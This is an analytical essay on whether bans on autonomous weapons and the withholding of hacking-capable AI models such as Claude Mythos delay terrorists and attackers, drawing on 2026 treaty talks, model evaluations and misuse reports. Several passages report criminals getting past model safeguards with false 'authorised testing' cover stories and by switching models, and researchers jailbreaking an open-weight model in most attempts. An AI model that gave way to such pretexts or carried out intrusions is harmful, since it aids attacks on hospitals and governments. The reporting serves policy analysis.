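4. It therefore leaves those states defenceless.

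Terrorists mostly ignore treaties. Some armed groups that want recognition have promised to give up mines, but a small cell has no such reason to hold back. Laws against keeping explosives are still useful even though terrorists ignore them, because they let the police act before anyone dies and make suppliers careful about their customers. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to work similarly, through each member's laws on what its companies may make and export.

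The wording of the ban therefore matters, because a treaty that only restricted how armies use the weapons would let factories keep making them. In 2016 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on development and production as well as use, partly because armies rarely confine a weapon to the harmless cases its defenders describe. For example, armies used cluster munitions widely in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006, although defenders of the weapons had imagined firing them at a lone military target in an empty desert.

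Thomas Callender, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, argued that terrorists could already build autonomous weapons from civilian parts. He was responding to *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film from the Future of Life Institute in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down senators and student protesters. Callender pointed out that Amazon sold small quadcopters that could fly a programmed route, that the newest iPhone could recognise faces, and that software for sifting social media posts was widely available. He added that nobody would ban trucks just because jihadists drive them into crowds.

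Callender was right about the components, but terrorists would still have to make them work together on a moving aircraft, test the result without attracting attention, and repeat the work hundreds of times. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed despite its money and scientists. Activists who want a treaty would have good reason to publicise a terrorist attack by an autonomous swarm. But in November 2026 they claimed only that armed forces had in select instances used independently striking drones in conflict zones, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Callender's claim was probably premature in 2017, but it becomes more accurate every year as the components get cheaper and easier to use.

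The claim that a ban binds only the law-abiding conflates terrorist groups with governments that decline to join. Terrorist groups cannot join a treaty and already break the law, whereas a government that stays out can build the weapon legally and has the factories to do so. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, and Christopher Korpela, who directed its robotics centre, focus on such governments in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*. They argue that states agree to limit weapons only when they share an interest in doing so, and that the states investing most in autonomy do not. In their view, a treaty would therefore either be too vague to matter or deprive its members of a technology that could decide a war.

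Members could also cheat. An inspector can measure a drone's wings and weigh its warhead, but whether the drone needs a pilot may depend on software that its owner can change in an afternoon. In this respect, a ban on autonomous weapons would resemble the ban on biological weapons more than the ban on mines. Wallace's worry about secret work by states is therefore harder to answer than Ackerman's about people who build robots at home.

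The final step, that a ban leaves its members defenceless, is the weakest. The 2015 letter did not call for a ban on defensive weapons, and Walsh gave the Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects ships, as an example. More recent proposals would also let armies keep many autonomous weapons. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately understand, predict or control. A well-understood system that shoots down drones could remain legal under such rules. Police facing a drone swarm over a stadium need to bring it down, and a weapon that targets people would not help them.

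Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marine, rejected the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, his response to the 2015 letter. He argued that only a swarm can defend against a swarm, and that whether the software looks for machines or people is a detail. If he is right, a state that joined the ban could turn its defences into banned weapons very quickly, which makes the ban easier to break. But an army with thousands of drones built to shoot down other drones could still defend itself, and it could convert them if an enemy broke the treaty first.

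Nasu and Korpela describe a drawback of a ban that has nothing to do with terrorists. They expect autonomous weapons to call off attacks when their sensors detect civilians, and more precise weapons to need less explosive. They also argue that the law already forbids weapons that behave unpredictably or that nobody can direct at lawful targets. Human Rights Watch doubts that software will ever interpret gestures and tone of voice well enough to tell a fighter from someone trying to surrender. If Nasu and Korpela are right about precision, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths even if it kept the weapons from terrorists. Their point about existing law does not help the argument about terrorists, because terrorists ignore existing law too.

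### Factories and workshops

The best argument for a ban concerns the quantity of weapons that states produce. Engineers in several countries could have designed a good automatic rifle in the 1940s, so invention alone cannot explain why so many guerrillas carry Kalashnikovs. Simpson's explanation is that the Soviet Union armed its favoured insurgents with them, and that after it collapsed the rifles turned up in failed states and dictatorships. He offers this as a reason for serious arms control. It also supports the letter's prediction, because a state had to make the rifles in bulk before insurgents could get them.

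A ban acts on manufacturers, which governments can locate and penalize. To take an invented example, a group of four people who each need two days to build and test an autonomous drone would need 500 days to make 1,000. A factory might make that many in a day, and if it supplied thirty armies, some of its drones would probably reach the black market. The mine ban offers some support for this argument, because groups that could no longer get factory-made mines had to build their own one at a time.

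The best reply is that most parts of an autonomous drone are already mass-produced. Factories make small drones for photographers and farmers, and programmers share image-recognition software that anyone can download. Mines are different, because no product on sale in shops can be turned into a mine by installing software. If the group in the example bought finished drones and copied existing software, each drone might take two hours of work. Four people working eight hours a day could then prepare 16 drones daily, and 1,000 in about nine weeks. Explosives might still hold them back, but governments already restrict those. A ban on weapons would not affect the companies that make the other parts, because nobody is proposing to ban camera drones.

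The claim is largely right about crude weapons. A ban might make them a little scarcer or less reliable, but a competent group could probably still make them. The claim is less convincing for the weapons in *Slaughterbots*, which fly as a coordinated swarm and pick one face out of a crowd. Making thousands of drones do that reliably would take years of expensive testing, and armies are the most likely to pay for it. If they do, thieves and defectors can pass on the software, as they did with hacking tools. If the testing isn't done, terrorists would have to wait for civilian technology to catch up, which might take many years or very few. A ban would therefore delay terrorists from getting the most dangerous versions for an uncertain length of time, but would delay the simplest versions little or not at all.

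Simpson made a similar distinction in 2015. He thought a ban might hold for advanced weapons, which a limited number of actors build in visible industries, but not for the sort of thing "you can build in your basement".

### Giving up the weapons alone

Simpson agreed with the letter that the world would be better without these weapons. His main objection was that this does not justify Western governments in giving them up alone. War is bad for humanity too, he argued, but a country may prepare for one as long as other countries might attack it. The world gets the full benefit only if every country abstains. If one country abstains and its rivals don't, the weapons still exist and that country lacks them.

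This is a good argument against unilateral restraint, but not against a treaty that rivals also keep. Simpson accepts that a ban is justified if it can be made to "stick" with rivals and enemies. He treated the letter as a request for a self-imposed ban because nearly all the signatories were Western, as were the governments and companies he thought they were addressing. Walsh instead described the letter as a proposal for an arms control agreement.

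Simpson asks, for example, whether the officials who armed American infantry in the late 1940s should have refused to develop the M16 rifle. Their refusal would not have kept Kalashnikovs from guerrillas, because the Soviet Union made those rifles, but an agreement that the Soviet Union kept might have done so.

A state that abstains from autonomous weapons on its own at least has none to lose or leak. But if several other states are developing them, terrorists could still get them through one of those states' carelessness, so abstaining would probably delay terrorists only briefly. Abstaining might also make it easier to win other governments' support for a treaty, although the state could instead offer to give up the weapons if its rivals do the same.

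### Autonomous functions in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given both sides a strong reason to automate drones. Often a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. The steering is autonomous, but the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, because a person chose what to hit. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, though some experts think fully autonomous ones are only months away. Outsiders often cannot tell how much of a particular attack a human controlled.

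The arms race that the letter's signatories feared has therefore begun, driven by the need to defeat jamming. Police also rely on jamming, so the software the race produces could help terrorists too. A Western government would hardly have prevented the race by renouncing autonomous weapons in 2015, because Russia and Ukraine would still have needed drones that could get past each other's jammers.

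Ukraine was nevertheless among the states that supported a protocol on autonomous weapons in 2026 or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This is a little surprising, because Ukraine had suspended its membership of the mine ban treaty a year earlier. It may think that rules would restrain Russia, or it may have expected Russia to block them whatever Ukraine said.

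### Votes and negotiations

The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports votes of 152 to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024. The voting record for the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) shows 164 to 6. The 2024 resolution lists proliferation to "unauthorised recipients and non-State actors" among the dangers, so most governments have at least formally endorsed the worry about terrorists. But it did not require them to give up any weapons, and it set up consultations instead of treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, opposed negotiating.

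When the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel and North Korea were among eight countries that abstained, according to the United Nations. These votes give some support to people who doubt that a treaty would bind the countries they fear most.

Countries have negotiated over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members and protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules and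 about a dozen against. Press reports of the conference put the number in favour nearer 100, and some counted only the 50 or so that wanted a strict timetable. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back during the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but other accounts agree on the outcome. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

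The members have given themselves two years to draw up this instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts may recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. Government experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument, and the members have now decided to draw one up, but either Russia or the United States can still prevent it from becoming law.

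Nasu and Korpela correctly predicted that states investing heavily in the technology would refuse a ban. This does not show that the United States would gain nothing from supporting one, because American opposition is part of the reason there is no treaty. Callender feared that a ban would constrain the United States while rogue states carried on. That also looks unlikely, since no treaty can bind the United States without its consent, and it could refuse to join until Russia and China did.

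Supporters of a ban could now negotiate elsewhere without the countries that object, as governments did with mines in the 1990s. Such a treaty would bind only its members at first. It might still discourage other producers, though autonomous weapons matter far more to the major armies than mines did. Its effect on terrorists would depend heavily on whether they could get the weapons of the states that stayed outside.

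### American policy in 2026

American policy permits autonomous weapons but requires reviews, testing, and a design that lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Callender quoted the same wording in 2017 as proof that the United States was leading the world in responsible use.

The rules may soon loosen. In April 2026 the Pentagon quietly revised its guidance on choosing targets, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Formosa Deportiva's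 *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the report, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

The reference to adversaries is an example of the demand route. Military planners in Moscow and Beijing can cite the American guidance to justify their own programmes, and none of the three governments needs to mention terrorists to make its case.

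Congress has shown some interest in setting limits of its own. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). But the Pentagon is also reorganising to use more of these weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

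## AI models withheld in 2026 and how soon substitutes appeared

Nobody can stop terrorists from buying camera drones, but a company that trains a leading AI model can choose who uses it. It can offer a *closed model*, which people can use only through services the company controls, so the company can watch for misuse and cut users off. Or it can publish an *open-weight model*, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which the company cannot take back. *Withholding* a capability means not releasing it, or releasing it only to selected users.

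The best-known early case is GPT-2, a program for generating text. In February 2019 its developer, OpenAI, published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. By then, other researchers had already built a copy. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, considers the episode a false alarm in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026). He thinks the ability to write text was not what limited disinformation.

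In 2026 the worry was hacking, and there were two separate decisions to withhold, one by a company and one by the US government.

### Anthropic's decision in April

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's staff were more worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits and combine these into a complete attack, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. That work normally takes experts a lot of time, which helps explain why attackers have used only 5% to 6% of discovered flaws, a figure given in Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

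Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing. Eleven founding partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and 40 other organisations could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic offered them $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. It expected the defenders' advantage to be temporary. Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous capabilities, said in April that the world should prepare for such abilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months", according to *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*.

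A closed substitute for Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, appeared almost at once. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, able to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that some people argue the fears about Mythos were exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched it on several hacking tests and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is fairly weak evidence about what an uncontrolled release would have done, because OpenAI could still block requests and ban users, and it had its own programme for vetted defenders.

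Others argued that substitutes had existed all along. *Model Panic*, a paper from R Street, a Washington think tank that opposes most restrictions on open models, reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results by running several older open-weight models in parallel on the same software. But it is easier to find flaws in software after someone has announced that it has serious ones. Also, the firms showed that older models could find flaws, while Anthropic was mainly worried about models exploiting them.

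### The government's order in June

In the second week of June Anthropic released two more powerful models. It gave Mythos 5 to members of Glasswing and put the similarly capable Fable 5 on general sale, with blocks on questions about hacking and biology. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned officials about a way round the safeguards. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

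Two weeks later the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the right to restore the restrictions. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he did not think the process was optimal.

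Anthropic gave defenders a head start with a model it held back from the public, while the government's order took away a model that people were already using, and defenders lost it too for the first two weeks. The order was also legally unusual, because the Commerce Department had advised companies for years that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the order.

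### GLM-5.2 and the British estimate

R Street dates the release of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), to 13 June, the day after the order. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), gives 16 June for the open weights. Neither date shows that the order caused the release. Training and testing such a model takes months, so Zhipu must have almost finished GLM-5.2 before the Commerce Department acted, and the order could have changed the launch date by a few days at most.

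The shutdown may well have won Zhipu's model some users. Zhipu's founder lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". R Street plausibly claims that the shutdown helped Chinese developers, but it gives no figures for how many customers switched.

GLM-5.2 was not a good substitute for Mythos 5. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. SecureWorld's *Alert* was headlined as showing that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at finding bugs, but its independent figures are for one type of flaw and the comparison is with Claude Code, a programming tool the public could already use.

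AISI has tried to measure how far open-weight models are behind in general. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used this method:

1. Give each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, which range from easy enough for a data analyst to hard enough for an expert with ten years' experience. Allow five attempts at each.
2. Let each model attack simulated company networks. The main one has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to conquer, which AISI thinks would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours.
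3. Find the closed model that did about as well as the open-weight one.
4. Count the months between their release dates.

GLM-5.2 came out in June and did about as well on the short tasks as the best models from February, so it was four months behind. On the simulated network it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so there it was almost seven months behind. AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed to between 4 and 7 months, from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

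AISI acknowledges that the estimate has limits. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the staff did not try very hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so AISI may have slightly underrated those models. The new range also comes from just two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than a closed model seven months older. Most importantly, the method only measures gaps that have already closed. In June it could show that open-weight models had caught up with February's closed ones, but AISI warned that this did not predict how soon they would match the unusually large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

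### Why later tests disagree

Two newer open-weight models soon provided evidence on that question, but the results seem to conflict. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Zhipu followed with GLM-5.3 in August.

AISI and CAISI's joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models. GLM-5.3 looked much stronger in Anthropic's tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) put it in the same class as Mythos Preview, and *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the detailed scores. But the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models by a wide margin, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in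 controlled tests, researchers say*. A comparison by Semgrep, which sells tools for checking code, showed GLM-5.3 doing even worse at finding flaws (*GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*).

| Open-weight model | Tester | Task | Its result | Closed models' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | Take full control through a flaw in Chrome | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
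| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | Attack a simulated network in 32 steps | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Build a complete exploit for a flaw in Chrome | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 (14%) |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | Finish a multi-stage attack at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | Semgrep | Find flaws in code (score combining hits and false alarms) | 23.8% | Claude Opus 5, 65.6% |

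The findings conflict partly because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are different models. Anthropic tested both on a second, harder set of exploit tasks. Mythos succeeded on 6%, GLM-5.3 on 4% and Kimi K3 on none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. This is consistent with the joint government test, in which Kimi K3 did poorly at building exploits.

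The testers also compared the Chinese models with different American ones. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which was more than five months old when Anthropic published the comparison. Irregular used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3 came out, so CAISI's estimate and Anthropic's comparison largely agree, although the Chinese model sounds backward in the first and alarming in the second.

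Success rates from different teams can't be compared directly, even when the teams test the same flaws. In the joint test, the leading American models took full control in about half of the 41 cases. When Anthropic ran the same benchmark, Mythos Preview achieved a complete exploit in 14% of attempts. The models in the joint test may have been newer, or the two teams may have allowed different amounts of computing or counted success differently.

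A model can also be good at one part of hacking and bad at another. GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos at exploiting flaws, but in Semgrep's test it scored slightly below its predecessor at finding them. Irregular credited GLM-5.3 for finishing a scenario even once, which overstates the model's ability if an attacker gets only one chance, but attackers can often try again. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that Irregular also studied how GLM-5.3 found flaws in open-source code, and concluded that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successes it examined. A model that has memorised the correct version of a program can spot what somebody has changed, but that won't help with code it has never seen.

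Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has called for tighter rules, so its findings deserve some suspicion, but they hold up fairly well on the central point. CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The gap between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts could be chance. Epoch AI, which does not sell a rival model, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox.

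By the autumn, anyone could download a model that was roughly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Fasano and colleagues got past the downloadable model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, including a false cover story. They also used a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, to chain two publicly known flaws into an exploit. This cost $20.40 and took eight hours of work by the model and 20 minutes by a person.

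### Distillation and theft

Releasing an AI model can speed up the development of substitutes through *distillation*, which means training another model on its outputs to copy part of its ability. The copier sends the released model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model on the answers. Closed models are vulnerable too, because the copier doesn't need the model's parameters. The developer can try to spot suspicious customers, but they can spread their questions over many accounts, so only withholding the model from everyone outside the company rules out distillation by outsiders.

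Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. If he is right, Moonshot worked quickly, because Fable 5 was on sale for less than a week before the June order and for about two weeks between its return and Kimi K3's launch. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so the copied answers would contain little of it. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had trained its model on other things.

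GLM-5.3 complicates this explanation. According to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, Zhipu says the model started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its hacking ability from further training on longer and more varied tasks. If so, a company can get close to Mythos without having Mythos to copy. But Zhipu has an obvious reason to deny copying, and outsiders cannot inspect its training data.

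In April the White House argued that distilled models look comparable to the originals on selected tests but do not match their full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and cited the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, Zhipu's model at the time. If the White House was right, withholding a model preserves part of the lead even after others have copied what they can.

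Theft could end the lead immediately, because someone who stole a model's parameters would have the model without paying to train it. Just Security reports that at least one group has already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers. That is less serious than stealing the parameters, because Anthropic can shut off access that runs through its own computers. Even selected users add to the risk, because each has its own employees and suppliers.

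Anyone who stole a model would still need expensive hardware to run it. In April Lambert made a rough guess that running a model the size of Mythos would take about 100 top-end chips and cost $10,000 a day, which he gave as a reason not to panic about teenagers. That would exclude most teenagers, but an intelligence service could easily afford about $3.7 million a year, and a successful criminal gang might find it a reasonable expense.

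Rivals may have gained something from the announcement alone. Anthropic said publicly that a general-purpose model could build whole attacks by itself, so other developers knew the effort would produce results. Baptista and Chen describe GLM-5.3 as one of several Chinese products presented as an answer to Mythos. The security company 360 had claimed in June that its own system was equivalent to Mythos, though nobody independent had checked the claim. Chinese companies were already racing to match American models, so the publicity probably affected what they advertised more than what they built. The publicity would also have been hard to avoid, because Anthropic could not ask 50 organisations to fix thousands of flaws without explaining why.

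### Who has misused which models

The evidence of actual misuse involves models weaker than Mythos. In October the American security company CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had used AI in attacks between May and August. One group worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises the findings, which Wired reported.

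The Spanish and English group broke into at least 15 health care organisations in Argentina and seems to have stolen medical records from at least one. It used one AI agent to direct the attack and another to carry it out. The Chinese-speaking group broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia. A person chose the plan, and then the AI attacked on its own. The Indonesian-speaking group had the least skill, but it still got into several government sites with tools that anyone could find.

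All four groups used versions of Claude for most of the work and open-weight DeepSeek models for some of it. They often got past the safeguards by telling the model they were doing authorised security testing. Switching between models also helped, because one might do what another had refused to do. They almost always used older models, and they found no new flaws. They attacked organisations that had neglected ordinary precautions, and AI let them do so faster and against more targets.

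Withholding Mythos could not have prevented these attacks, since the hackers did well enough with tools already on sale. Their main tool was a closed model whose developer could have banned them, so open-weight models were at most part of the problem. However, CrowdStrike learned about these groups only because they had left their servers open to the public. A more careful group running an open-weight model on its own machines would be much harder to detect, so the true share of attacks using open-weight models could be higher than these cases suggest.

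At least one case was more sophisticated. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that spies used DeepSeek and another commercial model, together with an AI hacking suite called ARTEX, against several valuable targets. A hacker also used ARTEX with Claude against South Korean banks. R Street also notes that people on Russian-language forums discussed how to strip the safety controls from GLM-5.2, though discussing this is far from carrying out a successful attack.

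Misuse of GLM-5.3 is harder to trace. In late October developers disclosed so many critical flaws in popular software that people called the month "Black October". Attackers with a Mythos-class open-weight model might have found some of them, but so might defenders, who now have the same tools. A disclosure also doesn't mean anyone was attacked. CrowdStrike thought practical obstacles would probably prevent immediate widespread use of PHP2Shell, one of the best known of these flaws.

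### Did the delay help defenders?

Supporters of withholding can cite Glasswing, whose members, according to Fasano and colleagues, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 in August cannot exploit a flaw that the software's maker fixed in April, as long as users have installed the patch. Hospitals and schools benefit even without access to Mythos, because they use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else.

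The number of flaws that members found overstates the benefit, because some of them will have gone unpatched for a long time. Once a patch is out, organisations often take weeks or months to install it. When WannaCry struck in 2017, a patch had been available for two months. Hospitals and schools also rely on old software that nobody updates any more, and they cannot afford the best protection.

Critics reply that restrictions mainly burden defenders, who obey them while criminals find another way. Two days after the June order, a large group of security specialists sent the administration an open letter calling the order misguided. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, asked whether such a restriction reduces risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer". Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments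 in allied countries lost the models without warning, and argue that countries that depend on American AI for their defence now have to plan for losing it again.

Defenders also use open-weight models. The security firm Tenzai used Zhipu's models to help win a three-month contest to find flaws in real networks, according to Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to fight off an attack in July. A rule that kept such models off the market would have denied them to both companies.

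The critics' argument fits the June order much better than Glasswing, which was designed to give defenders the model first. Still, the order may have done some good. If Fable 5's safeguards were easy to get around, attackers could have had abilities close to those of Mythos 5 in June, about two months before GLM-5.3 came out. The order removed that opportunity for 18 days and ended with Anthropic's promise to fix such problems. But the government could perhaps have got the same promise by asking Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline for repairs, while letting the defenders who already had Mythos 5 keep it.

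Lambert has partly changed his mind about how much this delay matters. In April he called it a "total blessing" that open-weight models took 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed ones could do. GLM-5.3 took about four months to catch up on exploits. More than a month after its weights came out, he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. His reason was that GLM-5.3 was now available and little seemed to have changed. He accused people who feared open models of making a prediction that was about to fail.

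Black October came next, and on 30 October Lambert published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), in which he largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it. He thinks "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period in which the software industry must change how it works, at great expense, and he gives more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability but not disaster. He still expects people to muddle through.

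Even without Black October, his original argument has a weakness. GLM-5.3 arrived after the makers of the most important software had spent four months using Mythos to find and fix flaws. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it while most of those flaws were still unfixed. A quiet September is therefore poor evidence that an April leak would have been harmless, and withholding Mythos may be part of the reason September was quiet.

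## A model of whom withholding delays

Security executives who opposed the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models argued that it hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Even if they were right, the order could have done more good than harm, because it would still have delayed attackers, though for less time than defenders. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) offers a mathematical model that separates the question of who is delayed more from the question of whether withholding does more good than harm.

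### Marginal risk

Commey starts from the idea of *marginal risk* in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). The paper defines it as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that an open-weight model creates, compared with closed models or older tools such as web search. This is the counterfactual effect of releasing the model, measured in harm. If an AI model repeats biological information that anyone can read on Wikipedia, the marginal risk from doing so is close to zero, however alarming the information looks.

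They ask analysts to take six steps:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it.
2. Establish how much risk exists already.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions.

Of seven published studies that they checked against this list, six were incomplete.

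In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because they knew of no criminals who had successfully used open-weight models for this. They considered the marginal risk from faked sexual images of real people considerable, because open-weight image models had already made these much easier to produce. The first judgement has held up poorly since the open-weight GLM-5.3 came out, though they had warned that it assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attack and defence.

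Marginal risk also depends on the date. Publishing Mythos Preview's parameters would have added much less risk in September 2026, after GLM-5.3, than in April. Kapoor and colleagues added that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risks against the benefits. Commey attempts to weigh them, and estimates separately how long withholding a model would delay each kind of actor.

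### Random waits

Commey distinguishes three groups. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as intelligence services and organised criminals, can steal a withheld AI model, distil it, buy access to it through middlemen, or use a foreign model instead. *Opportunistic adversaries* have few resources and use whatever is easy to get. *Defenders* are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

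When a company withholds an AI model, each group has to wait for a substitute. Commey treats the wait as random. Each group finds substitutes at a yearly rate, λ, and its average wait is 1/λ years, so a group with a rate of 2 waits six months on average. The chance of finding a substitute in the next month stays the same however long the group has already waited. If a group has several independent routes, its total rate is the sum of their rates. For example, 0.5 for theft and 1.5 for distillation would make 2.

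In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait about a year, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 17 months. He chose these numbers as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

He then calculates how long each group can expect to have the capability, counting later years for less. With a discount rate of ρ, this expected time is λ/(ρ(λ+ρ)), which rises with λ. Withholding therefore favours sophisticated adversaries over defenders if and only if the adversaries' λ is higher. With the baseline rates and Commey's ρ of 0.35, out of a maximum of 2.9 discounted years, the adversaries get about 2.1 and the defenders 1.9. The adversaries' advantage is roughly two months.

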